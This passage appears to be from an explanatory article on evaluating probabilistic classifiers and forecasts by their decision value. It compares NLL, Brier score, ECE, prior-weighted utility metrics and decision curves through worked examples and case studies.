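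A gets better scores because they average over other thresholds too. A leads to the wrong decision for thresholds between 0.09 and 0.15, and B for those between 0.15 and 0.30. At a threshold of $c$, the wrong decision increases the loss by $|0.15-c|$. Adding up these increases with the Brier score's equal weights gives 0.0036 for A and 0.0225 for B, and the difference of 0.019 equals A's lead in Brier score. A is the better choice for a user whose threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, but at the doctor's threshold of 0.10, A leads to the wrong decision and B to the right one.

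### Metrics with a stated weighting

Schneider and colleagues propose choosing the weighting openly. Their prior-weighted utility metrics, which are proper scoring rules, average the loss from decisions over a distribution of decision problems that the researcher considers plausible. For two-class decisions, they use a beta distribution that peaks at $c=0.10$. Its median of 0.148 corresponds to treating a missed case as about six times as bad as a false alarm, and 90% of its weight lies between ratios of 29 to 1 and 1.7 to 1.

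To test the metrics, they trained ten classification models on each of five datasets and repeated the evaluation 100 times with different splits of the data. They then compared each metric's ranking of the models with the ranking by decision costs. The table gives the median Kendall's $\tau$, where 1 again means identical rankings.

| Dataset | NLL | Brier score | ECE | New metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
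| Bank marketing | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Radar signals | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Mushrooms | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Sonar signals | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The new metric did best on every dataset, but it had an advantage because Schneider and colleagues drew the test decisions from the same distribution that defines the metric. The NLL also did well, with an average $\tau$ of 0.61 across the datasets. This means it ordered about 80% of model pairs correctly, compared with about 85% for the new metric and 69% for ECE. For ordinary yes-or-no decisions, a better in-domain NLL is therefore fairly good evidence of better decisions.

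Other kinds of decision gave much worse results. In top-$k$ selection, a user picks only the few candidates with the highest predicted probabilities, as a recommendation system does. On the mushroom data, $\tau$ was −0.24 for both the NLL and the Brier score and −0.29 for ECE, so models with better scores tended to make worse selections. The NLL averages over all the mushrooms, while the user's result depends only on those at the top of the list. The new metric for top-$k$ selection had a $\tau$ of 1.00 on the mushroom data, but only 0.24, 0.09 and −0.11 on three of the other four datasets.

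Schneider and colleagues also tested regression models that could decline to predict for a fixed penalty. For predictions of wine quality ratings, $\tau$ was −0.48 for the NLL and 0.66 for the new metric. The NLL's implied weighting probably contributed to this difference, because for such decisions it gives most weight to cases where the penalty for declining is almost zero.

### Tests with real costs

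Experiments that use the same cost distribution for the metric and the decisions can't show what happens when the researcher guesses the costs wrongly. To test this, Schneider and colleagues moved the peak of the distribution used for the decisions from 0.10 to 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90, without changing the metric. Agreement with decision costs fell only slightly, and the metric remained among the best.

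They also ran three case studies with economic payoffs. In one, a Belgian wind farm sells electricity a day in advance and pays a penalty when its output differs from its bid. If a forecast is too uncertain, it can be better not to bid. The models forecast output for December 2024, and they compared each metric's ranking of the models with the ranking by profit. The median $\tau$ was −0.16 for the NLL, −0.24 for ECE and 0.16 for the new metrics.

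Schneider and colleagues' claim that only the new metrics have a stable positive relationship to profit is stronger than their evidence. A $\tau$ of 0.16 means that only about 58% of pairs were in the right order, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile included zero for every metric. The results come from one wind farm and one month.

The other case studies were more favourable. In credit approval, where costs differed for each customer, the new metric for two-class decisions agreed best with the lender's results. For choosing loans within a fixed budget, the top-$k$ metric came second.

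### When nobody knows the decision in advance

Ranking models by NLL already weights the decision thresholds, so the NLL isn't neutral even in a general benchmark. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) restates a classical result that every proper score corresponds to some decision problem. Researchers who publish a general benchmark may not know who will use the models or how much harm errors will cause, which is a good reason not to build it around one user's threshold. Any single ranking still depends on a weighting, which they can either choose or inherit from the metric.

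Stating a weighting explicitly does not necessarily make it a better guess at which thresholds matter to a user. The beta distribution that Schneider and colleagues use peaks at exactly the doctor's threshold of 0.10, yet model A also comes out ahead on the metric built from it, by 0.016. The distribution gives enough weight to thresholds between 0.15 and 0.30 for B's mistakes there to outweigh A's. No average can rule this out for a particular user, so Schneider and colleagues recommend several such metrics instead of one.

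Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, average over a different unknown, the cost of declining a model's answer. A wrong answer that the user accepts costs 1, and declining costs $\gamma$, so the user should accept whenever the model's stated chance of error is at most $\gamma$. With equal weight on all values of $\gamma$ and a large number of classes, their cost for one answer simplifies to

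$$(s-A)^2+(1-A)$$

where $s$ is the confidence and $A$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with a confidence of 0.8 costs 0.04 if it is right and 1.64 if it is wrong. The average is simply the squared error of the confidence plus the error rate. Estienne and colleagues can also put more weight on low values of $\gamma$, which punishes confident errors more heavily, and they recommend this where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

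Medical researchers have a way to avoid choosing a weighting at all. A decision curve shows a model's net benefit at every threshold $t$, as *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) explains:

$$\mathrm{NB}(t)=\frac{\mathrm{TP}}{N}-\frac{\mathrm{FP}}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

TP is the number of sick patients the model would have selected for treatment, FP is the number of healthy patients it would have selected, and $N$ is the total number of patients. The table applies the formula to the two models from the treatment example.

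| Threshold | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.063 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

A doctor with a threshold of 0.10 can see that B is better, while a doctor with a threshold of 0.20 can see that A is better. Whoever builds the benchmark doesn't need to know either threshold. However, there is no overall winner when the two models' curves cross, and this version works only for yes-or-no decisions.

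If researchers know what decision the forecasts will be used for, they can score the resulting decisions directly. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) does this by computing the profit from the best action under each forecast. It also describes scores that give more weight to the outcomes that matter most to a user, such as those above a critical level.

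The intended use can change which method looks best, even on the same dataset. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet using one network design. An ordinary single network was highly competitive at declining uncertain images, but deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting images from unknown classes. A team that only needs to decline uncertain images could reasonably avoid the extra computation of an ensemble.

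### What researchers recommend reporting

Medical guidance is the most specific. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome and calls a few of them essential. The next table compares its advice with that of other recent work.

| Source | What papers should report |
|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | A stable main score, the posterior probability of superiority and the minimum detectable difference, on several datasets where possible |
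| *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* | Confidence intervals for each score and a measure of how stable the ranking is |
| Gillis and Trappenberg | Several metrics, with methods compared at equal computation where possible |
| Schneider and colleagues | Decision costs for at least two kinds of decision, with the weighting stated, next to the usual metrics |
| *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* | AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and the spread of predicted probabilities for each outcome |

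The first two recommendations are about whether a difference is real, and the last two are mostly about whether it matters. A paper that follows only one pair could still mislead its readers. A confidence interval around a difference in NLL doesn't show a doctor which model leads to better treatment, and a decision curve from a small test set may show differences that are due to chance.

Researchers can address both problems by reporting how uncertain the difference in decision costs is. In the treatment example, B lowers the decision cost by 0.9 for each sick patient and raises it by 0.1 for each healthy one, so it looks better than A only if more than 10% of the tested patients are sick. The true share is 15%. In a test of 100 patients, the share would be 10% or less by chance about one time in ten, and B would then not look better. In a test of 1,000 patients, this would almost never happen.
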